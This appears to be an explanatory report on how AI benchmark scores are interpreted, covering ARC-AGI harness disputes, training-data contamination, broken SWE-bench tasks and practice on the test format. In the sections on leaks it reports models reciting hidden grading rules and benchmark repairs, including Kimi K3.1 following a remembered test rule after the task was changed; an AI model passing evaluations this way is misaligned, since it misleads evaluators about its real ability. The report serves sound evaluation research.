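The Opus 4.5 result comes from ARC Prize (2025). OpenAI reported the GPT-5.5 result itself, and the directory TAAFT lists it in *ARC-AGI-2*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's result for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

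A refinement loop improves a candidate answer step by step, using feedback. On an ARC task, a model first proposes a rule, often as a short computer program. Software applies the rule to the example pairs and identifies where the output is wrong. The model revises the rule and tries again until it gives the correct output for every example. ARC tasks suit this method unusually well because the examples come with their answers, so the software can reject a wrong rule without needing the answer to the test grid.

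The company Poetiq built the loop in the table around Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the score by 23 points and multiplied the cost by about 38, so a set of 120 tasks would cost about $3,720 instead of $97. Poetiq reported a similar gain for Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly $60 a task.

Commercial models also do some of this internally when they reason at length. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle. This puzzle didn't require the extra checking, but on a harder task it gives the model more chances to notice a mistake.

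A new harness does not explain the later rise from 37.6% to 95.8%, because ARC Prize's policy is to give commercial models no harness and no tools on the first two tests. A model receives the task and returns a grid. OpenAI and its rivals could still have improved their models by making them better reasoners or by training them on this kind of puzzle.

### Signs of practice

ARC Prize thinks training on ARC puzzles played a part. In the files that models receive, each colour is a number from 0 to 9, and the instructions don't mention ARC or say which number stands for which colour. But while reasoning about one task, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the correct ARC code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

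*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could go further. The developer could ask a model to invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically and then train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles that cover nearly every kind of rule the test makers are likely to use. The private tasks would still be new to the model, but they would resemble its training puzzles much more than Chollet had intended.

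The colour code does not prove that a model was specially trained for ARC, because researchers have discussed ARC online since 2019 and a model could learn the code from those discussions. ARC Prize could not tell whether companies had deliberately trained their models on ARC material, or how much such training had helped.

Leaked answers can't explain at least some of the high scores, because programs entered in the 2026 contest were tested on the fully private tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before, and that four teams passed 85%. All the winning systems can run offline.

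Those teams did design their systems for the test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It uses a freely available language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit on four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model write and test programs separately, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the score to the combination of many such choices and found no single choice that mattered most.

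Cheaper methods can solve some of the puzzles without a language model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 from a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that fit the examples and costs $0.000035 per task. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. So systems that can do nothing else can solve part of the second test, as they could with the first, but the scores above 85% came from large language models or from systems that teams tailored to the test.

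### ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games

ARC Prize launched the third test in March 2026 with a new format that it hoped would be harder to practise for. The test consists of 135 small games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells using only a few keys and a click. Each game has several levels that build on one another. The game comes with no instructions or stated goal, so a new player has to experiment, work out the rules and guess what counts as winning.

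The designers avoided numbers, letters and familiar symbols, and checked that a player pressing keys at random would almost never win. They published only 25 of the games and gave the other 110 different mechanics.

Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model took)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last one is worth a third of the total, and a model that stops after level three can score at most 40%.

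Squaring makes early progress hard to see. If a model completes every level but needs four times as many actions as the baseline, it scores about 6%. Halving its actions raises the score to 25%, and halving them again raises it to 100%. All-or-nothing marking has a similar effect, although the models of early 2026 mostly failed because they did not finish the levels.

The human baseline is also more demanding than it sounds. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI later estimated from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

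At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in November. All these scores are for the semi-private games, played through what ARC Prize now calls its standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model.

### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's researchers were surprised by the 7.8% score because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an old open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. When they looked at its attempts, they found that much of the trouble came from what the harness threw away (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

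The model reasoned privately about the game before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning as soon as the model had moved. On the next turn the model could see only its past moves and any short notes it had written in its replies, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model could no longer see its early moves either.

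The researchers turned on two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns. Compaction summarises the older part of a long record, which McFadyen and colleagues' software deleted. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI ran this experiment on its own model and had an interest in the result. But the settings were available to any customer, and the same model played the same games in both conditions. The published scores cover the two settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

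When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways itself. It called the second set-up the Provider Adapter harness, because it uses the memory features that each provider designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
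|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The level of effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the adapted one. This fits OpenAI's explanation. A model that has to work out the game afresh on every turn depends heavily on how much reasoning it can do in that turn, while a model that keeps its earlier conclusions can act on them. The adapted runs were also cheaper at every effort level. The adapted run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the standard run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

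With the adapted harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

### A diagnosis that was partly about the harness

In May 2026, before OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize tried to explain why models did so badly. It examined 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of failure.

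The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus found within six moves that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the picture it was meant to copy. Models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. A third failure was finishing a level without understanding why the moves had worked. Opus won the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level depended on pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from the mistake.

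OpenAI's finding casts doubt on part of this diagnosis, especially for GPT-5.5. ARC Prize observed that GPT-5.5 often found the right idea and then didn't stick with it. In one game it recognised that two objects mirrored each other's movements, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize described this as an inability to compress observations into a theory, but a model whose earlier reasoning had been deleted would behave in much the same way.

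Forgetting does not seem to explain every failure. Opus had almost the opposite problem when it carried its wrong theory about clicking into the next level. Even with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, so memory was only part of its difficulty. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness by writing better notes. It invented a shorthand for object positions, the effects of each control and its remaining moves, and carried this from turn to turn.

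ARC Prize had therefore found real weaknesses, but it attributed all of them to the models when some came from the combination of model and harness. Researchers could separate the two kinds by running the same model with its memory intact, but not by reading the transcripts.

### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize had set out its case for a common harness before OpenAI's experiment. It wants to measure how a model handles a task nobody has prepared it for. If engineers may build a harness for the test, the score partly reflects their work. A single minimal interface also lets readers compare different companies' models directly.

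*ARC-AGI-3* supports this with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses for three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the whole public set. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that a harness made for known games does not carry over to unknown ones.

That conclusion now looks too strong, at least for games of this kind. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, which Faisal reports came from games the team had never seen. ARC Prize describes the team's entry at an earlier stage as a small open model that turned each game into a programming problem and solved it by writing and running Python code. A well-designed harness can evidently help with new games in the same format, but the result doesn't show whether one helps with other kinds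 of tasks.

OpenAI replied that no test measures a model by itself. Its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way. On this argument, choosing a harness that removes the reasoning favours some models over others, even if every company's model gets the same harness.

Chollet largely accepted the point about memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a statement in which he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but said general settings available to all customers were fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

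OpenAI has the better argument on this setting. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning gives the model a handicap they did not have. ARC Prize's worry still applies to harnesses that contain a strategy for the games, and the standard harness is still useful for tracking one company's models over time. Publishing both scores is more useful to readers than choosing one, as long as nobody compares a score from one harness with a score from the other.

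In September, people compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how that score spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. Astra's score came from the adapted harness and Sol's from the standard one.

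### How much of the rise came from the models

Comparisons that change only the model or only the harness better show the effect of each. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% | 70.3% | 7.6 |
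| Standard harness to retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| Standard to adapted harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Standard to adapted harness | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Standard to adapted harness | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The widely quoted rise from 7.8% to 99.9% is 92 points. If the model changes first and the harness second, the model accounts for 55 of those points and the harness for 37, or about 60% and 40%. The split depends on the order, because if GPT-5.6 Sol gets the better memory first, the harness adds 25 points and the new model then adds about 62. In either order, the new model contributed more than half of the rise.

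The second calculation is rougher because its starting figure comes from the public games and its final figure from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in its launch paper, but as harder in its later testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the launch paper.

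The model's share would look much smaller with a harness built for the test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The higher score is somewhat generous because they reran every game that scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. ARC Prize has not verified it. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level.

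GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore do far more in July than its 7.8% score indicated, which matters when developers offer a low score as evidence of safety. The biggest change between July and September was in how much help a model needed. Sol came close to a perfect score on the public games only inside software that gave it instructions for investigating a game. Astra came close to one on the semi-private games with ordinary memory settings, and wrote its own shorthand and plans.

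None of these comparisons can show whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. A model with extensive practice on them would also do better in both harnesses and need few actions. The semi-private games differ from the public ones by design, which makes practice less useful but does not rule it out. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but declined to call it artificial general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, also thought it was probably a genuine advance. He was encouraged that the model built explicit symbolic descriptions of the games, which he had long argued for, but considered it unknown how robust that ability would be elsewhere.

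## How can leaked answers and practice for the test be told apart from ability?

Testers can often show that a model has seen some of a test's questions, but it is harder to work out how much this raised its score. The best check is a new set of equally difficult questions, although testers learn little from it about models that could solve nearly all the questions anyway. Practice on similar questions is harder still to separate from ability, because practice can teach a real skill.

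### How test questions reach the training data

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually have to infer a leak from a model's behaviour. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists the main ways a leak can happen. Text collected from the web may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss its questions. Data for later stages of training sometimes includes questions in the same style, and some developers add test questions on purpose.

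Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions from the MMLU benchmark to see how many were online. For 13.8% of them, the results contained much of the question's wording and the correct answer. The true share is probably higher, because the search returned only five results per question. However, finding a question online does not prove that any model trained on it.

Developers try to remove copies of test questions before training. A common filter looks for documents that share a long run of words, such as 13 in a row, with a test question. Even exact copies sometimes get through. Olmo 3's training data is public, and researchers found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in one part of it. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

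### Soft contamination

The ZebraLogic discovery was a by-product of *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, a February 2026 study by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues. They were looking for training items that match a test question in content but not in wording, which they call semantic duplicates. Training on such items is soft contamination. For example, MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single flat list, and Olmo 3's training data contained a function that did the same job with different code.

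The team examined about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text, including 1% of the pre-training data and all the data from later stages. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. For each test question, the team took the closest matches and asked a Google model whether learning to solve the matching training item would be enough to solve the question. The team found duplicates for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

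The CodeForces figure is less reliable than the MBPP figure. In a hand check, the Google model wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. It checked hundreds of pairs per problem, so even a low error rate could give most problems a false match, although a stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because any large collection of code will contain functions that do simple jobs with lists, and reading them is part of learning to program.

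Spiesberger and colleagues split a test in half, trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of the questions in one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, which asks questions about short stories, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves. The model had never seen the second half's questions, even reworded, so it could not have memorised their answers and had instead become better at questions of this kind. Training on exact copies helped about as much, while training on text that was only close in meaning made almost no difference.

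That improvement did not consistently show up on other tests. After the MuSR training, Olmo 3 did no better on another set of mystery stories, but it scored close to chance on that set, so a small gain might not have shown. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped even on ZebraLogic. Training on reworded MBPP exercises added 7 points on the unseen half and raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

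The researchers then tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated from the Olmo data that each MBPP exercise had about four duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. Adding duplicates of half of MuSR at that rate for each question raised three models' scores on the other half by 10 to 11 points compared with uncontaminated training. The total contamination was still high, because duplicating 125 questions at once made MuSR-style items 5% of the training examples. For Olmo 3, more than half of the difference arose because the uncontaminated model got worse during training. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude only that benchmark gains are partly shallow.

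### Asking a model to recite the test

If a model can write out a test question that isn't in its prompt, it has almost certainly trained on a copy. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies this check to four base models, which have finished their main training on text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote out its full text and reference answer.

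ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one HumanEval problem and then produced the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example".

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average over 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
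| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when leaked questions earn no credit, and its HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%. This adjustment underestimates ability, since the model could presumably have solved some of those questions unaided. ERNIE's true average is between 68.6 and 85.2.

Recitation checks also miss many leaks. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and revised reference solutions, yet by the strict rule ERNIE leaked only 6.1% of it. Small differences in the text hid a leak that was obvious on the original. A model that had learned from paraphrases would probably pass this check entirely.

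A less demanding version hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of their 513 MMLU questions and, in a separate test, one word of the question. On average across six models, they flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised. That figure is almost certainly too high, because language models are good at guessing missing words. On average, the models restored the missing word 47% of the time, but reproduced the hidden option exactly only 14% of the time.

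*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) provides the control this test needs by masking options in newly written questions as well as old ones. Three leading models guessed far fewer of the new options but still guessed some, probably because the options followed a pattern. Therefore, only the amount by which a model's success rate exceeds its rate on new questions suggests a leak.

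### Changing the questions

Testers can also reword a question and see whether the model still answers it correctly. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions, and average accuracy across the six models tested fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. But GPT-4o itself scored 9 points higher on the rewritten questions, which memorisation cannot explain. With 100 questions, chance typically moves one model's score by about 5 points, and the rewriting may have made some questions clearer and others more confusing.

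Changing a task so that the remembered answer is wrong gives stronger evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, on Terminal-Bench. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of those rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

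*Benchleaking* repeated the first part of the audit. While solving tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on 1. When the models were instead asked to list the instructions they had received, K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6. For one of those tasks, writing a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, so this example could reflect ordinary knowledge, but ordinary knowledge does not as easily explain the difference between the two models.

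The same researchers ran two models on 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE and on altered versions of those tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Yet DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit leaks, according to the research group Epoch AI. The models may have practised on similar tasks, or the altered versions may be harder.

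### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

A matched fresh set estimates how much of a score comes from memory. Suppose a model answers a share c of the public questions from memory and solves the rest with skill s, the proportion it gets right on new questions of the same difficulty. Then:

public score = c + (1 − c)s, so c = (public score − s) / (1 − s)

If a model scores 80% on the public test and 60% on fresh questions, c is 0.20 / 0.40, or 50%. The model has memorized half the answers, but this adds only 20 points to its score because it would have solved 60% of the memorized questions anyway.

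The result depends heavily on the two sets being equally hard. Suppose the fresh questions are harder, and a model with no leaked answers would score 70% on the public set and 60% on the fresh one. Then c is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. If such a model would score 80% on the public set, c is zero and no answers have leaked.

The comparison also loses its power as models improve:

| Score on fresh questions | Public score if the model remembers half the answers | Difference (points) |
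|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 |

The most careful matched set comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. The researchers then checked the match. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

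The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of those from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the text. But Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems.

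The leading models showed almost no drop on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They note that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula supports this reading, because a model that scores 95% on fresh problems and remembers half the public answers gains only 2.5 points. GSM1k can therefore show that the leading models had the skill, but not that their training data was clean.

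Leaks of GSM8K have continued. In 2026, ERNIE could recite 80.1% of it, compared with 0.8% to 5.1% for the other three base models. GSM1k will not stay fresh either, because its makers promised to publish it by June 2025.

*CoEval* (2026) measured the effect of a deliberate leak by training a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions and 74% on 100 fresh ones. Before this training, it had scored 62.5% and 53%, so the fresh questions were already about 10 points harder for it. Subtracting that from the 26-point gap after training leaves about 16 points for memorisation. This estimate depends on the model used for comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored only 3.5 points lower on the fresh questions, which would leave more than 22 points for memorisation.

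Memorising the 200 questions also raised the small model's score on the fresh questions by 21 points. The formula counts that gain as skill, although it came from training on the test.

### Splitting questions by date

When nobody has written a matched set, testers can compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. This suits contests and other tests that add questions regularly. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, combines a split by date with rewritten questions.

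Testing a model on questions published after its training data ends is an imperfect check for leaks. Developers often don't say exactly when that data ends, and a new question may closely resemble an old one. Later questions may also be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that earlier answers leaked. The question sets are often small too. AIME, for example, has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth more than 3 percentage points and a modest leak would be hard to detect.

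### What happened to SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and faulty questions. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

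They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that were missing from the instructions. One task was to improve the handling of Python type hints, and its tests loaded a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the instructions. For example, the tests for one task covered three faults in a mathematics program, but the instructions described only one.

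Because of these false failures, a model that solved every sound task but could not guess the hidden requirements would score only about 84%. The best models, at 80.9%, were therefore about three points below that limit.

The faulty tasks also helped expose leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions did not clearly ask for. In its private reasoning, the model mentioned the setting and roughly which software version had introduced it.

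OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task, trying different approaches over 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact repair for one task when given only its identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another repair word for word, and GPT-5.2 recalled a third repair from a fragment of the task description. These examples show that answers had leaked, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall, so they don't show how many points the leaks added to the models' scores. OpenAI's evidence therefore does not fully support its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful progress in real software work.

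OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer leaks there, and no model could recite a complete repair. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and based on their verdicts 249 were broken, or 34.1%.

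The faults alone cannot explain a rise of 57 points, because the same tasks were in the test throughout, but they make the final score hard to interpret. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. Nobody has established whether models passed the rest by guessing the missing requirements or remembering them, or whether the engineers were too strict.

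Faulty tasks can therefore raise or lower a score. Whether a project's maintainers would accept the code is a separate question. OpenAI also uses coding scores to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a test that rejects working code can make a model look safer than it is.

### Practice without leakage

A developer can give a model practice for a test without using any of the test's questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes training a model on the web pages that most resemble benchmark questions. Even the best matches resembled the questions only moderately. OpenAI's training of o3-preview on public ARC puzzles was also practice, because the scored tasks were different.

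Practice can still change what a test measures. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, and two colleagues call practice for a test "training on the test task." *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions from other sources. The older models improved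 much more, and the differences shrank to about half a point.

Leaked answers could also have produced the original differences, so the team changed the test format. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists the options and the model picks one. In a completion test, testers present each option separately and check which one the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In the table below, ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

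| Test | Gap between newer and older models, completion format (points) | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models' advantage depended on seeing a list of options, even on tests that did not normally use one. If they had memorised the MMLU answers, they should have kept some advantage in the completion format. They were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily know more.

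Practice for the test may also help explain why scores stay flat and then jump. Du and colleagues found a threshold on MMLU that remained when they used a smoother measure of success, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice lowered it. After 64,000 practice questions, models needed only roughly a twentieth of the training computation to begin to beat guessing. Some models that had seemed unable to do the test were mainly unfamiliar with the format.

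The study compares models that used equal amounts of computation, so it does not imply that progress was an illusion. Models that used more computation still scored higher after all the models had been given practice. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, and all of them predate models that reason at length.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applied the idea to mathematical reasoning. The researchers first trained each model on one problem with a known answer. The model then practised on the test questions without the answers, solving each one repeatedly and treating its most common answer as correct. Before this practice, versions that developers had tuned for reasoning beat the original 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared. Models that practised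 on only half the questions did nearly as well on the other half, so the practice had done more than reinforce particular answers.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But the practice they gave the models was also training in mathematics, so it may have improved the original model's reasoning as well as its familiarity with the test. One group of models, trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead even after equal practice, which suggests that some kinds of training add more than familiarity.

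Lack of practice can also hide ability. Wang and Heckel tested a model on an unfamiliar kind of task, diagnosing patients from hospital records. It scored poorly at first, but after practice it was about as accurate as human doctors.

Hardt and his colleagues do not regard practice as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where training at high altitude gave some runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. Giving every model the same practice before a test likewise makes comparisons fairer, although outsiders can do this only with models they can train.

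### Does keeping a test private help?

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturate about as much as public ones. This is weak evidence that leaks matter little, because it rests on only four private benchmarks. If keeping a benchmark private halved the saturation rate, we would expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

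Their saturation index does not detect leakage either, because it reflects how close together the best models score. Leaked answers can bring those scores together if they reach every leading model, or make the test look less saturated if they reach only one and push it ahead. ERNIE's 5-point lead over the other base models, for example, came from questions it could recite.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude more narrowly that secrecy alone does not keep a test useful for long. This is plausible, because secrecy does not prevent real improvement or practice on the format. In the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest, programs scored above 85% on puzzles that nobody outside the organisation had seen. Akhtar and colleagues had cited ARC-AGI as an expert-written benchmark that had resisted saturation.

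A private test set is still the best protection against memorised answers, but it is most reliable the first time testers use it, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues doubted that companies would train on the GSM1k problems they received, but held back a few others in case any did.

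## Does a pass show the skill the test was meant to stand for?

A model can pass a test without having the skill the test is named for, even if it has never seen the answers or specially practiced for it. Construct validity is how well a test measures the skill it is supposed to measure.

Few tests measure a skill directly. A driving theory exam, for example, consists of written questions, and examiners assume that people who answer them well will know what to do at a junction. Such assumptions often hold for people because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can solve research-level mathematics can nearly always count the mugs on a table. An AI model can have one of these abilities without the other. The Tiny Recursive Model could solve many ARC-AGI puzzles but could not read a sentence. Researchers therefore have to check, for each test, how much a pass implies about a model's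 other abilities.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. In each question, the test-taker must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase.

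Every question has a twin like this, which changes a word or two and has the opposite answer. A program that always picks the nearer noun gets one twin right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. The designers also tried to exclude questions that word association could answer. They ruled out one about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

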